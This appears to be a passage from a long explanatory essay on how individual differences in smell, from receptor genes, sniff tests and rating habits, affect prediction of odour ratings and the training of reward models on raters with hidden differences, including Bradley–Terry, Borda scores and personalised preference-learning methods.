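A shop wants to tell Nora how strong a new violet-scented drink will smell to her. It could test her OR5A1 gene, give her a vial of β-ionone to sniff, or look at how she rated other drinks. The gene test needs only one saliva sample in her lifetime. The sniff test measures her sensitivity directly, but only to the odorant in the vial. Her past ratings may already be on file, but most will be for drinks with other smells.

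### What a genotype adds

A gene that explains 13 percent of the variation in ratings does not make predictions 13 percent more accurate, because variance counts errors in squared units. This formula converts one into the other:

typical error with the genotype = typical error without it × √(1 − R²)

R² is the share of variation that the genotype explains, and the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a model predicts the average for everyone and has a typical error of 25 points on a 100-point scale. Accounting for a gene that explains 96 percent of the variation would reduce the error to 5 points, because 4 percent of the variation is left unexplained and √0.04 is 0.2. A gene that explains 13 percent would reduce it only to about 23 points, and one that explains 4 percent to 24.5.

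The table applies the formula to the receptor genes discussed earlier. For comparison, the last row shows what a person's own earlier rating of the same odour adds.

| What the model knows | What it predicts | Variation explained | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR5A1 genotype | Sensitivity to β-ionone | 96% | 80% |
| OR5A1 genotype | Rated strength of β-ionone | 21.6% (China), 31.9% (New York) | 11.5%, 17.5% |
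| TAS2R38 genotype | Rated bitterness of PROP | 29% | 16% |
| OR4D6 genotype | Rated strength of Galaxolide | 13% (China) | 7% |
| OR51B2 genotype | Rated strength of underarm acid | 4% (China) | 2% |
| One earlier rating | Rated strength of the same odour | 56% | 34% |

The 96 percent figure is for detection, while the other genetic figures are for rated strength or bitterness. The shop could therefore use Nora's OR5A1 genotype to predict whether she will notice a trace of β-ionone, but the genotype predicts her rating of a strong violet smell only modestly better than the average rating does.

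Even a perfect model of Nora would make errors, because her ratings vary from sniff to sniff. Among the Chinese participants of Li, Kamarck and colleagues, two ratings of the same odour correlated at 0.75. A model given every lasting fact about a person could therefore explain at most 75 percent of the variation, which would cut the typical error by half. The OR5A1 genotype achieves a little under a quarter of that.

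Adding more genes improves predictions slowly. With TAS2R4 added, the share of variance explained for PROP rises from 29 to about 36 percent, and error falls by 20 percent instead of 16. Even for the measures of smell that Trimmer and colleagues could explain best, error fell by only 5 to 11 percent. Errors will usually be somewhat larger for new people, because all these figures come from the people in whom researchers found the effects.

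An improvement in predictions that is small on average can be large for a few people. About one person in 40 carries the TAAR5 variant that makes the smell of fish harder to name. Testing for it would leave predictions for the other 39 almost unchanged, but it would identify the one who may not notice that fish has gone off.

### Why a sniff test can do better

A genotype describes one receptor, while a sniff test measures the combined effect of everything that influences how strong a smell seems. That includes other receptors and variants that the gene test can't read. It also includes age, smoking, infections, injuries and smell training, whose effects a genotype can't reflect because it stays the same throughout life.

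The figures from China suggest how much a person's earlier ratings help. If two strength ratings of an odour correlate at 0.75, the first explains 56 percent (0.75²) of the variation in the second and cuts the typical error in predicting it by 34 percent, three times as much as the OR5A1 genotype does for the strength of β-ionone in the same group. Averaging four earlier ratings would cut the error by about 44 percent, close to the limit of 50 percent.

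This comparison combines results from separate studies. A proper trial would give the same people both tests and see which better predicted their ratings months later. The sniff test would probably keep most of its advantage, because Keller, Hempstead and colleagues found that ratings more than a year apart differed about as much as ratings half an hour apart. But part of the advantage may come from rating habits. Someone who tends to give high numbers will do so in both the test and the later rating, which helps predict the number but doesn't show that the smell is stronger to them.

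A person's genotype may show more accurately than a quick sniff test whether they can detect β-ionone. Someone who can't smell it still has a one in four chance of picking the scented vial out of four. Two rounds reduce this to one in 16, and a full threshold test takes about 20 minutes. Someone who can normally smell it might also fail because of a cold. A gene test can help tell a temporary loss from a lifelong one. A single saliva sample can also cover every known receptor variant, whereas a sniff test needs a separate vial for each odorant.

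### Rating habits

A person's past ratings of other smells mainly show how they use the scale, at least for strength. *Decoding odor responses* (Jesgarzewsky, Bierling and Croy, 2026) analysed ratings from 41 people, nearly all young women, who smelled each of six odours 16 times. Its model used the odour, each person's general tendency to rate high or low, and recordings of breathing, heart rate and two facial muscles. The rating tendency explained 35 percent of the variance in strength ratings, and the odour explained 8 percent. For pleasantness, the odour explained 34 percent and the rating tendency 16 percent. The recordings added 4 to 5 percentage points in each case.

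Odour accounted for only a small share of the differences in strength ratings, partly because the researchers had tried to make all six odours equally strong. Still, a single number for each person captured much of how people differed. The shop needs that number to predict the ratings Nora will write on a form, but it doesn't help choose a drink for her, because adding ten points to every drink's rating leaves their order unchanged.

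On trials held back from training, the model explained 51 percent of the variance in pleasantness and 45 percent in strength. Retest correlations for such ratings often don't exceed 0.7. At 0.7, a model that predicted each person's stable response exactly could explain 70 percent of the variance, so there is more left to learn than Jesgarzewsky and colleagues suggest. They consider the model's results close to the best possible because 0.7² is 49 percent, but that is how much of the variance in one noisy rating another can explain.

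### The first DREAM challenge

Researchers need many ratings from each person to distinguish which smells that person likes from how high they rate everything. Keller and Vosshall (2016), in *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, collected a dataset that researchers still use. Sixty-one New Yorkers each came in ten times and sniffed 1,000 vials, which held 480 molecules at two concentrations, with 20 of the molecules presented twice. For every vial they could smell, they used sliders to rate its familiarity, strength and pleasantness, and how well each of 20 words described it. The published analysis covers 55 participants and excludes the six who performed worst on repeated samples and on telling high concentrations from low ones.

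The participants used words very differently. One applied "fish" to 505 of the 1,000 vials and three never used it, while the typical participant used it 21 times. Participants also used "musky" for unpleasant body odours, although perfumers associate musk with sweet, powdery scents. A model of one person therefore has to learn how that person uses words as well as how they perceive smells.

The DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge used 49 of these participants' ratings of 476 molecules. According to *DREAMTools*, which describes the software that scored such contests, teams predicted each person's ratings in one part and the average and spread across people in the other. The organisers scored predictions on 69 molecules whose ratings the teams had not seen. *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that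 the models accurately predicted strength and pleasantness and succeeded with eight of the 19 descriptive words, including "garlic", "fish" and "sweet". According to Jesgarzewsky and colleagues, the approach worked for group averages but did not consistently predict how one person describes an odour.

The individual contest scored models on whether they could tell which of the 69 molecules a given person would rate higher, which is a different task from predicting how Nora differs from other people. A model that predicts the average for everybody can do fairly well in the contest, because people agree to some extent about which molecules smell of garlic.

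The winning entry relied heavily on the average. Li, Panwar and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features*, trained a separate model for each person and each kind of rating, 1,029 in all. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Instead of training on the person's own ratings, they trained on a blend:

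training target = 0.2 × the person's rating + 0.8 × the average rating

The model learned to predict a blend of the person's own rating, weighted 0.2, and the average rating across people, weighted 0.8. If a person rated a molecule 90 for sweetness and the average was 40, the model learned to predict 50. The team tried several weights, and these worked best. For the descriptive words, training only on the person's own ratings gave the worst results, because a single rating is so noisy that the average often better predicts how the same person will rate similar molecules.

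The team gave a person's own rating the same weight, 0.2, for every molecule. That weight suits the many small, noisy differences between people better than the few large ones, so its low value doesn't mean that people hardly differ. If a molecule's average strength is 60 and a person can't smell it at all, the blended target is 48, only slightly weaker than average. A better model would give more weight to a person's rating when a repeat test or a genotype confirms it.

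### Learning a person's taste from a few ratings

Models can infer a person's taste from far fewer ratings if they first learn how people tend to differ. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. He also analysed Keller and Vosshall's odour ratings and another dataset in which the same people judged art, fashion and landscapes.

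In his models for ratings, each item has a position on eight dimensions that all raters share, such as how abstract or figurative a painting is. Each person has a weight for every dimension:

rating = baseline + weight₁ × position₁ + … + weight₈ × position₈ + personal offset for the item

A neural network summarises a few of a person's judgments in four numbers, which determine that person's weights. Higashi compared four versions of the model, each allowing people to differ in more ways than the one before.

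| Model | How people can differ | What it could mean for paintings |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | They can't | Everyone prefers figurative paintings equally strongly |
| D1 | In the size of their weights | Everyone prefers figurative paintings, some strongly and others barely |
| D2 | In the size and direction of their weights | Some people prefer abstract paintings |
| D3 | Also in offsets for single items | Someone loves one painting for reasons that none of the dimensions capture |

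He tested every model on people whose judgments it had not seen in training. The model received some of a new person's judgments and predicted the rest. The next table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for the average rating and for D1.

| What people rated | Ratings given to the model | Using the average | Using D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 |
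| Artworks | 100 | 0.435 | 0.554 |
| Photographs (new to the model) | 100 | 0.425 | 0.443 |
| Jokes | 20 | 0.341 | 0.381 |
| Pleasantness of odours | 100 | 0.513 | 0.512 |

D1 did better than D0 in eight of the ten main datasets. The gains look small partly because the average already predicts many items well. When two artworks had almost the same average rating, so that the average could not predict which one a person would prefer, D1 predicted correctly 62 percent of the time.

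For faces, D2 added almost nothing in most of the datasets, so people mainly seemed to differ in how much weight they gave to the same qualities. For artworks, D2 raised the correlation by a further 0.021. The raters' weights ranged from abstract to figurative, and 28 percent of the raters fell on the opposite side from the average, so the average points in the wrong direction for them. Unlike people who lack a working receptor, these raters were one end of a continuous spread rather than a separate group.

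Even this spread depended on who the raters were. When 129 people, mainly students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, the gain from D1 was 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the original group. Higashi showed that having fewer raters and ratings did not explain the difference, but he could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale did. A developer therefore can't assume personalisation will help customers in one country as much as it helped a panel in another.

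Predicting a person's judgments from someone else's profile can be less accurate than using the average. In a task where people arranged faces by how similar their personalities seemed, a person's own profile gave a correlation of 0.352, compared with 0.302 for the average and 0.259 for another person's profile. If two members of a household share an account, a shop may therefore serve both of them worse than if it ignored their histories.

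### Why odour liking showed no gain

For odours, neither D1 nor any other setting that Higashi tried did detectably better than the average. The largest gain was 0.006, which could be chance. His main analysis used the 55 raters and the 421 molecules, out of 480, that they had smelled at comparable dilutions. A simpler method, which predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, gained only 0.010 even with 200 ratings per person.

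After Higashi removed each rater's average and each molecule's average, 68 percent of the variance remained. When people smelled the same molecule again, the remaining differences in their two ratings correlated at only 0.31. If each difference is a stable preference plus independent noise, 31 percent of the remaining variance is stable. Stable personal preferences then make up 0.68 × 0.31, or about 21 percent, of the total variance. Noise, which can't be predicted, makes up about 47 percent. These estimates rest on the 20 repeated molecules, so the true figures could be rather different.

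The retest figure is also close to the lower of the two hypothetical values considered earlier for the ranking study by Arshamian and colleagues. If it also applies to that study, the molecule mattered more than twice as much as personal taste.

A model that knew everyone's stable preferences perfectly would have cut the typical error by 17 percent compared with a model that knew only the averages. Using one earlier rating of the same smell by the same person would cut it by about 5 percent, and using the average of four would cut it by about 11 percent. If Lena rates a smell 30 points lower than her average and the smell's average would suggest, the best guess is that her next rating will be only about 9 points below that level. The shop should therefore let her try it several times before concluding that she dislikes it.

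The lack of a detectable gain is compatible with the large effects of single receptor genes, because Higashi's models are built to find preferences that extend across many odours, such as a liking for sweet smells. A faulty OR5A1 gene mainly affects β-ionone, and a person's ratings of garlic and vanilla don't reveal whether they have that fault. Even a gene that explained 30 percent of the variation for one of the 421 molecules would explain less than a tenth of a percent of the variation across all of them.

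D3 has offsets for single items, so it comes closest to describing a specific anosmia, but Higashi trained it only on faces. It did not improve predictions for new faces in any dataset, and in one it reduced the correlation from 0.441 to 0.203. An offset for one item has to come from information about that item, such as a sniff test or a gene.

The way Keller and Vosshall collected the ratings would also hide many anosmias. Participants who smelled nothing moved on to the next vial without rating its pleasantness, so ratings are missing from the people with the most unusual sense of smell. Receptor genes also tend to affect how strong a smell seems more clearly than how pleasant it is. Participants did not recognise 70 percent of the samples they could smell, and unfamiliar samples tended to receive ratings near the middle. People may have stronger and more stable preferences about coffee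 or coriander than about an unfamiliar chemical.

With only 55 raters, the analysis could have missed real shared preferences. Higashi concludes that predictable differences in these data are small or undetectable, but thousands of raters and more repeats might still reveal them. The winners of the DREAM challenge found a little personal information in the same ratings, but they trained on about 400 molecules per person and also predicted odor strength and descriptive words, where personal habits are more pronounced.

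### What models of mixtures leave out

Drinks contain many odorants, and their effects do not simply add up. In *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) predict how receptors respond to each molecule, combine the responses according to concentration, and use the result to predict how the mixture smells. They report 92.2 percent accuracy on real mixtures.

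That accuracy measures how well the model matches one description of each mixture. It doesn't show whether the model would be right for Nora, who might find the raspberry juice sharper without its violet note. Because the model calculates responses receptor by receptor, a developer could try weakening the responses that her genotype affects. To check the result, they would need ratings of the same mixtures from people with known genotypes or sniff-test results, rather than average descriptions.

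### When to collect genetic data

The law is stricter about genetic data than about most other customer data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to process genetic data unless an exception applies. For a shop, the usual exception would be the customer's explicit consent, which the customer must give freely for a stated purpose and can withdraw. The regulation also requires companies to collect no more personal data than the purpose needs, so it would be hard to justify sequencing a customer's whole genome to recommend a drink.

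In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility. It also bars employers with 15 or more employees from using it to decide hiring, pay or dismissal and, with few exceptions, from asking for it. This matters to food companies that recruit tasting panels from their own staff. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so those insurers could still use genetic data against a panelist.

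Consent also affects which data a model learns from. Li, Panwar and colleagues note that the DREAM challenge had ratings from only 49 people because some participants did not allow the organisers to use theirs. If people with certain backgrounds or health conditions refuse more often, the model will fit them less well, and the developers may not be able to tell.

A sniff test doesn't require DNA, but its results can still reveal private information. One gene explains nearly all of the difference in sensitivity to β-ionone, so a good test of that odorant almost reveals a person's genotype. A poor sense of smell overall can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease, so European regulators could treat the results of a broad smell test as health data, which have the same special protection as genetic data. Profiles built from ratings also need care, and Higashi did not publish his raters' profiles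 because somebody could misuse them in hiring or surveillance.

If the shop only wants to recommend a drink, it can let Nora sniff the drink, ask whether she notices violets, and store her answer. This costs less than a gene test, probably predicts her strength ratings better, and reveals nothing about her relatives. A gene test is easier to justify when researchers want to know why people differ, when they need to tell a lasting loss from a temporary one, or when nobody can send the person samples. Even then, they can test the few variants they need, record the results, and delete the rest of the sequence.

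## Training a reward model on people who sense differently

Even when raters sense the options differently, a reward model's single score for each option follows an exact rule, though few developers intend to apply it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every option has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers option a to option b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

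P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. Adding the same number to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising this loss:

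loss = − sum over all recorded choices of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A choice adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90 percent, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10 percent.

The formula allows for noise, since a rater who is nearly indifferent may choose differently each time. But it uses one set of rewards for everyone, so opposite preferences between two options cancel out, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out. With three or more options, the result is harder to predict.

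### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

An option's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited, and training can set each option's reward freely, the fitted rewards rank the options in order of their Borda scores.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For every option a, this gives

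sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all other options c = sum of P(a preferred to c) over all other options c

where P is now the true share of people who prefer a. The right side is a's Borda score multiplied by the number of other options. The left side is the same sum as the model predicts it. Now add ½ to both sides, which is σ(0), the value for comparing a with itself. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all options, including a. This function f is the same for every option and always rises with t. Therefore a has a higher reward than b exactly when a has a higher Borda score.

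Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later found it independently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for what they call hidden context, meaning anything, such as the rater's identity or mood, that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, count reward models among several kinds of AI system whose training amounts to a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

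### Three drinks

Suppose a company tests a floral drink (A), a plain one (B) and one that tastes slightly off (C). Sixty percent of people smell the floral note and always rank the drinks A, B, C. The other 40 percent don't smell it and find A merely sour, so they always rank the drinks B, C, A.

Sixty percent of people prefer drink A to B, and 60 percent prefer it to C, so its Borda score, the average of these shares, is 0.6. Forty percent prefer B to A and everyone prefers B to C, so B scores 0.7. Forty percent prefer C to A and no one prefers C to B, so C scores 0.2. The fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

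| Comparison | True share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair, and it gets the majority between A and B backwards, predicting that 58 percent prefer B to A when only 40 percent do. Each drink's average is still correct, as the proof requires (for A, the predicted 42 percent against B and 78 percent against C average 60). More data would not help, because no single set of rewards fits these choices. If everyone shared the same rewards and B always beat C, A could not do equally well against B and C.

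The company then uses the rewards to train a model that proposes recipes, with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal outcome:

new share of a recipe ∝ starting share × e^(β × reward)

The number β sets how strongly training favours reward over the starting behaviour. If the model initially proposes the three drinks equally often, each drink's share of the proposals changes as follows.

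| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

A reward gap of 0.31 is enough to make the floral drink almost disappear, although most people like it best. B is a defensible compromise because nobody ranks it last, but the company did not choose it as a compromise and may well believe that most customers prefer it. The company is now giving 60 percent of customers their second choice when it could have sold both drinks.

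### What the scores depend on

The Borda score counts choices, so it ignores how strongly people feel. In an invented example, the floral group rates A, B and C at 9, 1 and 0, and the others rate them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 5.4, 1.4 and 0.4, so A is far ahead. If the floral group instead rates them at 2, 1 and 0, and the others at −9, 2 and 1, everyone makes the same choices as before, but A's average falls to −2.4, the worst of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average ratings from such choices, however many choices it has. They also point out that ignoring intensity has an advantage, since a system that gives great weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

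The scores also depend on which other options are in the test. Suppose the company adds three more plain drinks that are nearly identical to B, so that people split evenly between any two of them. A still scores 0.6, but each plain drink now scores 0.58, so the floral drink comes out on top even though no one's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options in crowded regions, but someone first has to decide which options count as close, and for drinks that depends on who is tasting. Nora may find juice with a trace of β-ionone nearly identical to the same juice without it, while Omar may find the two entirely different.

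Raters can also gain by misreporting. If just over a third of the floral group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

Real reward models can do worse than the theorem suggests because they can't set each option's reward independently. They calculate it from a description of the option, using the same calculation for thousands of options. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model which adds up weighted features can rank C above B even when every rater prefers B. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong.

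### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no new data. Their distributional preference learning replaces each option's single reward with a range of possible rewards. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the loss for a choice of a over b is

loss = − log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

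where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a row of fixed reward levels. The loss then depends on how often a random draw for a would exceed a random draw for b.

The bell-curve version can match the three drinks almost perfectly. B and C get narrow ranges close together, with B just above C. A gets a very wide range with a mean slightly above theirs. A random draw for A beats either alternative about 60 percent of the time, while B nearly always beats C. The company can see from the wide range that A divides people. A cautious company can rank drinks by a low point of each range instead of the mean, which puts A last.

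Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this caution on chatbot data in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. The data did not show the model which question each rater had answered. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to trick prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of pairs. The version with fixed levels did so in 32 percent when ranking by its mean, but in only 13 percent when ranking by the lowest hundredth of its range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The benefit came from the cautious ranking, since ranking by the mean did worse than the ordinary model.

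The method can also estimate how much hidden context matters in a dataset. It divides the variance of the predicted means by the sum of that variance and the average variance within the ranges. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

A wide range still doesn't show who likes A, or even that anyone has a lasting preference, since momentary noise also widens it. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, which is that each option gets a separate range. Suppose the company sells two drinks in a gift box. If the same people like both drinks, everyone else gets two they don't like, but if each drink appeals to different people, everyone gets one they like. A distributional model can predict the same pair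 of ranges for both boxes.

### Inferring a hidden variable for each person

Developers need several choices from the same rater to find out which preferences go together. If everyone in the three-drinks population compares A with B and A with C, 60 percent choose A both times and 40 percent never do. If each person instead made independent choices with a 60 percent chance of picking A, 36 percent would choose it twice and 48 percent would choose it exactly once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is.

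*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that infers a latent variable z, a short list of numbers, for each person. One network, the encoder, reads some of a person's choices and estimates a range of likely values for z. A second network uses z and an option to predict that person's reward for the option. Training favours correct predictions and penalises estimates of z that stray far from a standard bell curve, so the encoder should make z distinctive only when that improves predictions. On two language tasks with users whose preferences conflicted, Poddar and colleagues report rewards that were 10 to 25 percent more accurate than those of earlier methods.

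The method requires choices to be grouped by person, but it doesn't require anyone's identity. It also estimates how uncertain z is, so it can pick the questions that would reveal the most about a new customer. For the three drinks, asking about A and B would be enough, whereas asking about B and C would reveal nothing.

The sizes of the inferred rewards are harder to interpret. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the inferred differences are larger for someone who always makes the same choice than for someone who wavers, even if both enjoy the drinks equally. Poddar and colleagues found that rewards on very different scales made it harder to train one model for many users, so they added a step to keep the rewards within bounds. A company that averaged the raw rewards would also give consistent raters more influence than erratic ones.

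A more basic failure is that the model may learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the method on descriptions of pets written for two simulated types of user, who disagreed only about dogs and cats. It correctly predicted 99.7 percent of choices with one language model and 75 percent with a larger one. They then tested it on varied chatbot answers with four types of user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. With the larger model, it was 57.1 percent accurate, no better than an ordinary reward model at 57.4 percent, and the encoder gave every user almost the same z.

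Kim and Kim explain that noisy choices make z unreliable early in training, while the reward network can already predict many choices from the answers alone, so ignoring z is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. To counter this, they create an artificial opposite for each rater by reversing all of that person's choices, and train the encoder to give the two raters opposite values of z. This raised accuracy on the four types to 62.2 percent.

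A receptor variant seems especially likely to cause this failure because it affects only the comparisons that include the odorant, so accounting for it improves the model's predictions little on average. The invented opposites also work better for differences in preference than for differences in the ability to smell something. Reversing Omar's love of violets produces someone like Lena, but reversing the choices of someone who can't smell violets doesn't produce someone who can.

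### Keeping several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues look for a set of reward functions without inferring anything about individual raters during training. Each function explains a different subset of choices that are compatible with one another. A function belongs in the set if no alternative matches all the choices it matches and at least one more. Economists call such a solution Pareto-optimal.

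The search starts with a pool of random reward functions and puts the recorded choices in random order. It discards every function that gets the first choice wrong, then every remaining one that gets the second choice wrong, and so on. If all the remaining functions fail on a choice, the search skips that choice. Once only one function is left, the search reshuffles the choices and starts again, which gives priority to different raters each time. The winners, with small random changes, form the next pool. For a new person, the developer picks the function that best matches a few of that person's choices.

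With two simulated groups of raters, the method found a suitable reward function for both groups, while the comparison method did so for only one. On the trick prompts described earlier, the average of its reward functions scored the harmful answer higher in 17.6 percent of pairs, with no special adjustment for caution.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, what is best for each group is always Pareto-optimal. But some Pareto-optimal rankings are ones that no one holds. In the three-drinks data, one person's choice of B over A can be combined with another person's choice of A over C to support the ranking B, A, C. If the starting pool contains all six possible rankings, about a third of the searches end in a ranking that no one holds. Some of these rankings put C above B, an order every rater rejects. In this small example, a few choices from a new customer would rule out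 the false rankings. With hundreds of drinks and occasional mistaken choices, there would be many more to exclude. The published tests of the method involved only two groups.

### Adapting to a new person from examples

All these methods work best for new people who resemble someone in the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that adapts to people with unfamiliar preferences. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. It trains on many people's choices, learning to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. It can then use a new customer's choices as examples and predict the next one without retraining.

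Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone are not enough to infer a person's rewards. They prove that a simplified transformer stays wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples, because it averages a person's choices and converts the average to rewards with a fixed linear formula, while the true relationship is curved. The proof is narrower than their conclusion, because under the Bradley–Terry model enough varied choices do determine a person's rewards. A network that learned the curve could in principle recover them. In simulations, however, GPT-2, a small standard language model, showed the same problem. It correctly predicted 93 percent of choices for people like those in training and 69 percent for people with unfamiliar preferences.

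Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a common model of decision-making, evidence builds up at random around a steady trend until it reaches one of two limits. If a choice of a counts as +1 and a choice of b as −1, that model gives

r(a) − r(b) = ½ × average choice / average response time

With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar people rose to 88 percent.

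Sun and colleagues also tested the method on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. After 16 examples from people held out of training, accuracy was 63 percent without response times and 71 percent with them. After four examples, it was 58 percent without them and 61 percent with them. But the model was given each person's own ratings of the foods, so it had to learn how people act on their likes but didn't have to learn what they like.

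Response times for smells would need careful handling, because someone may hesitate over a faint odour that is hard to detect, even if they strongly like or dislike it once they detect it. A developer could check for this by timing how long the same people take to say whether they smell anything.

### When the hidden cause is a receptor

Raters with a specific anosmia, the inability to smell a particular odorant, usually don't know they have it, so they can't report it for a developer to add to the data, as they could a preference for short answers. Croy, Negoias and colleagues (2012), in *Learning about the Functions of the Olfactory System*, note that about a fifth of people have an impaired sense of smell but that few of them complain. That figure is for general loss, which should be easier to notice than a specific anosmia, so asking raters about specific anosmias would probably reveal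 even less. Discussion among the raters wouldn't remove the difference in what they can smell either.

Receptor differences also don't divide people into a few groups. *Is It Possible to Predict the Odor of a Molecule* describes unusual sensitivities to single odorants as more the rule than the exception, and how well a person smells one odour is only weakly related to how well they smell another. In Madagascar, Razafindrazaka and colleagues also tested whether people with different β-ionone genotypes could recognise the smell of gas. They found no difference between the genotypes, but 199 of the 206 participants recognised the smell, so the test was unlikely to reveal one.

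The number of types of people grows quickly with the number of odorants considered. For three odorants from the human body, *The specific biochemistry of human axilla odour formation* gives insensitivity rates of about 22 percent for androstenone, 21 to 26 percent for the underarm acid discussed earlier, and at least 20 percent for another acid in sweat. The androstenone figure comes from one laboratory, and other studies report rates from 1.8 to 75 percent. If the three insensitivities are independent, there are eight types of people, with slightly under half of the population smelling all three odorants and about 1 percent smelling none.

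Genes that lie far apart in the genome are inherited almost independently. If ten receptor genes each have two common variants, a person can have any of three genotypes for each gene, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Many of these would be rare, and neighbouring genes such as OR5A1 and OR4D6 tend to be inherited together. For some genes, only people with two weak copies sense differently. If that were true of all ten, there would still be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types, more than most panels have members.

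A method that sorts people into groups needs twice as many groups for each yes-or-no difference it separates, so eight groups can separate only three differences. Any further difference stays mixed within each group, where the Borda score again determines the outcome. Response times don't solve this, because Sun and colleagues' theory averages the choices and times of several raters with the same rewards, and a panel may have only one person of each type.

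It is more economical to describe people by separate factors, one for each important odorant:

reward(drink, person) = shared reward(drink) + sum over odorants of weight(person, odorant) × amount(odorant, drink)

Omar's weight for β-ionone would be positive, Lena's negative and Nora's close to zero. Ten such weights can describe any combination of sensitivities. If the weights depended only on genotype, the model would need at most 21 numbers for a given drink (a baseline and two adjustments for each of the ten genes) instead of a separate reward for each of the 59,049 types. The formula assumes that the effects of odorants add up, so the model needs extra terms for mixtures in which they don't.

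Developers already use similar models for chatbots, but with general factors learned from the data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several methods at equal size on product recommendations. One used two user prototypes, and two others used eight and sixteen factors. The latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues did best, so that method doesn't always collapse, and having more factors is not enough by itself.

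Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each person shared weights plus personal deviations. The weights can be negative, so one factor can represent both Omar and Lena. An earlier method that allowed only positive weights did no better than guessing when it had a single factor and the raters had opposite tastes. On simulated raters, a person's own fitted preferences predicted 91 percent of new choices, compared with 52 percent for one shared set. But on two large collections of real chatbot ratings, the personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions. When they planted an artificial preference in one of these collections, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method would probably have found strong differences of that kind if the ratings had contained them.

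Higashi's general factors also brought no detectable gain for odours. Factors for single odorants avoid one cause of that failure, but the model has to learn each odorant's weight separately, from drinks that contain it. Eldagla and colleagues found that when a model adapted to a new person from only five comparisons, its predictions were about one percentage point worse than when it used the shared preferences.

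Five comparisons would be too few even for a single odorant. Suppose people who smell and like the floral note choose the floral drink four times out of five on average, while people who can't smell it choose at random. If the company assumes that anyone who picks that drink at least four times in five can smell the note, it will miss about a quarter of those who can and wrongly include nearly a fifth of those who can't. Testing ten odorants this way would take 50 comparisons per person and still produce many errors.

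A developer who knows which odorant divides the panel can give each rater a sniff test or a gene test and add the result to the model's input. The context is then no longer hidden, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can learn separate rewards for people who smell the note and people who don't. In the three-drinks example, one yes-or-no answer per rater would let the model predict every comparison correctly. If no responsible gene is known, as with the aldehydes, the developer has to use the sniff test. For differences that nobody has thought to test, the developer can use only the raters' repeated choices.

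## Choosing one product or answer for everybody

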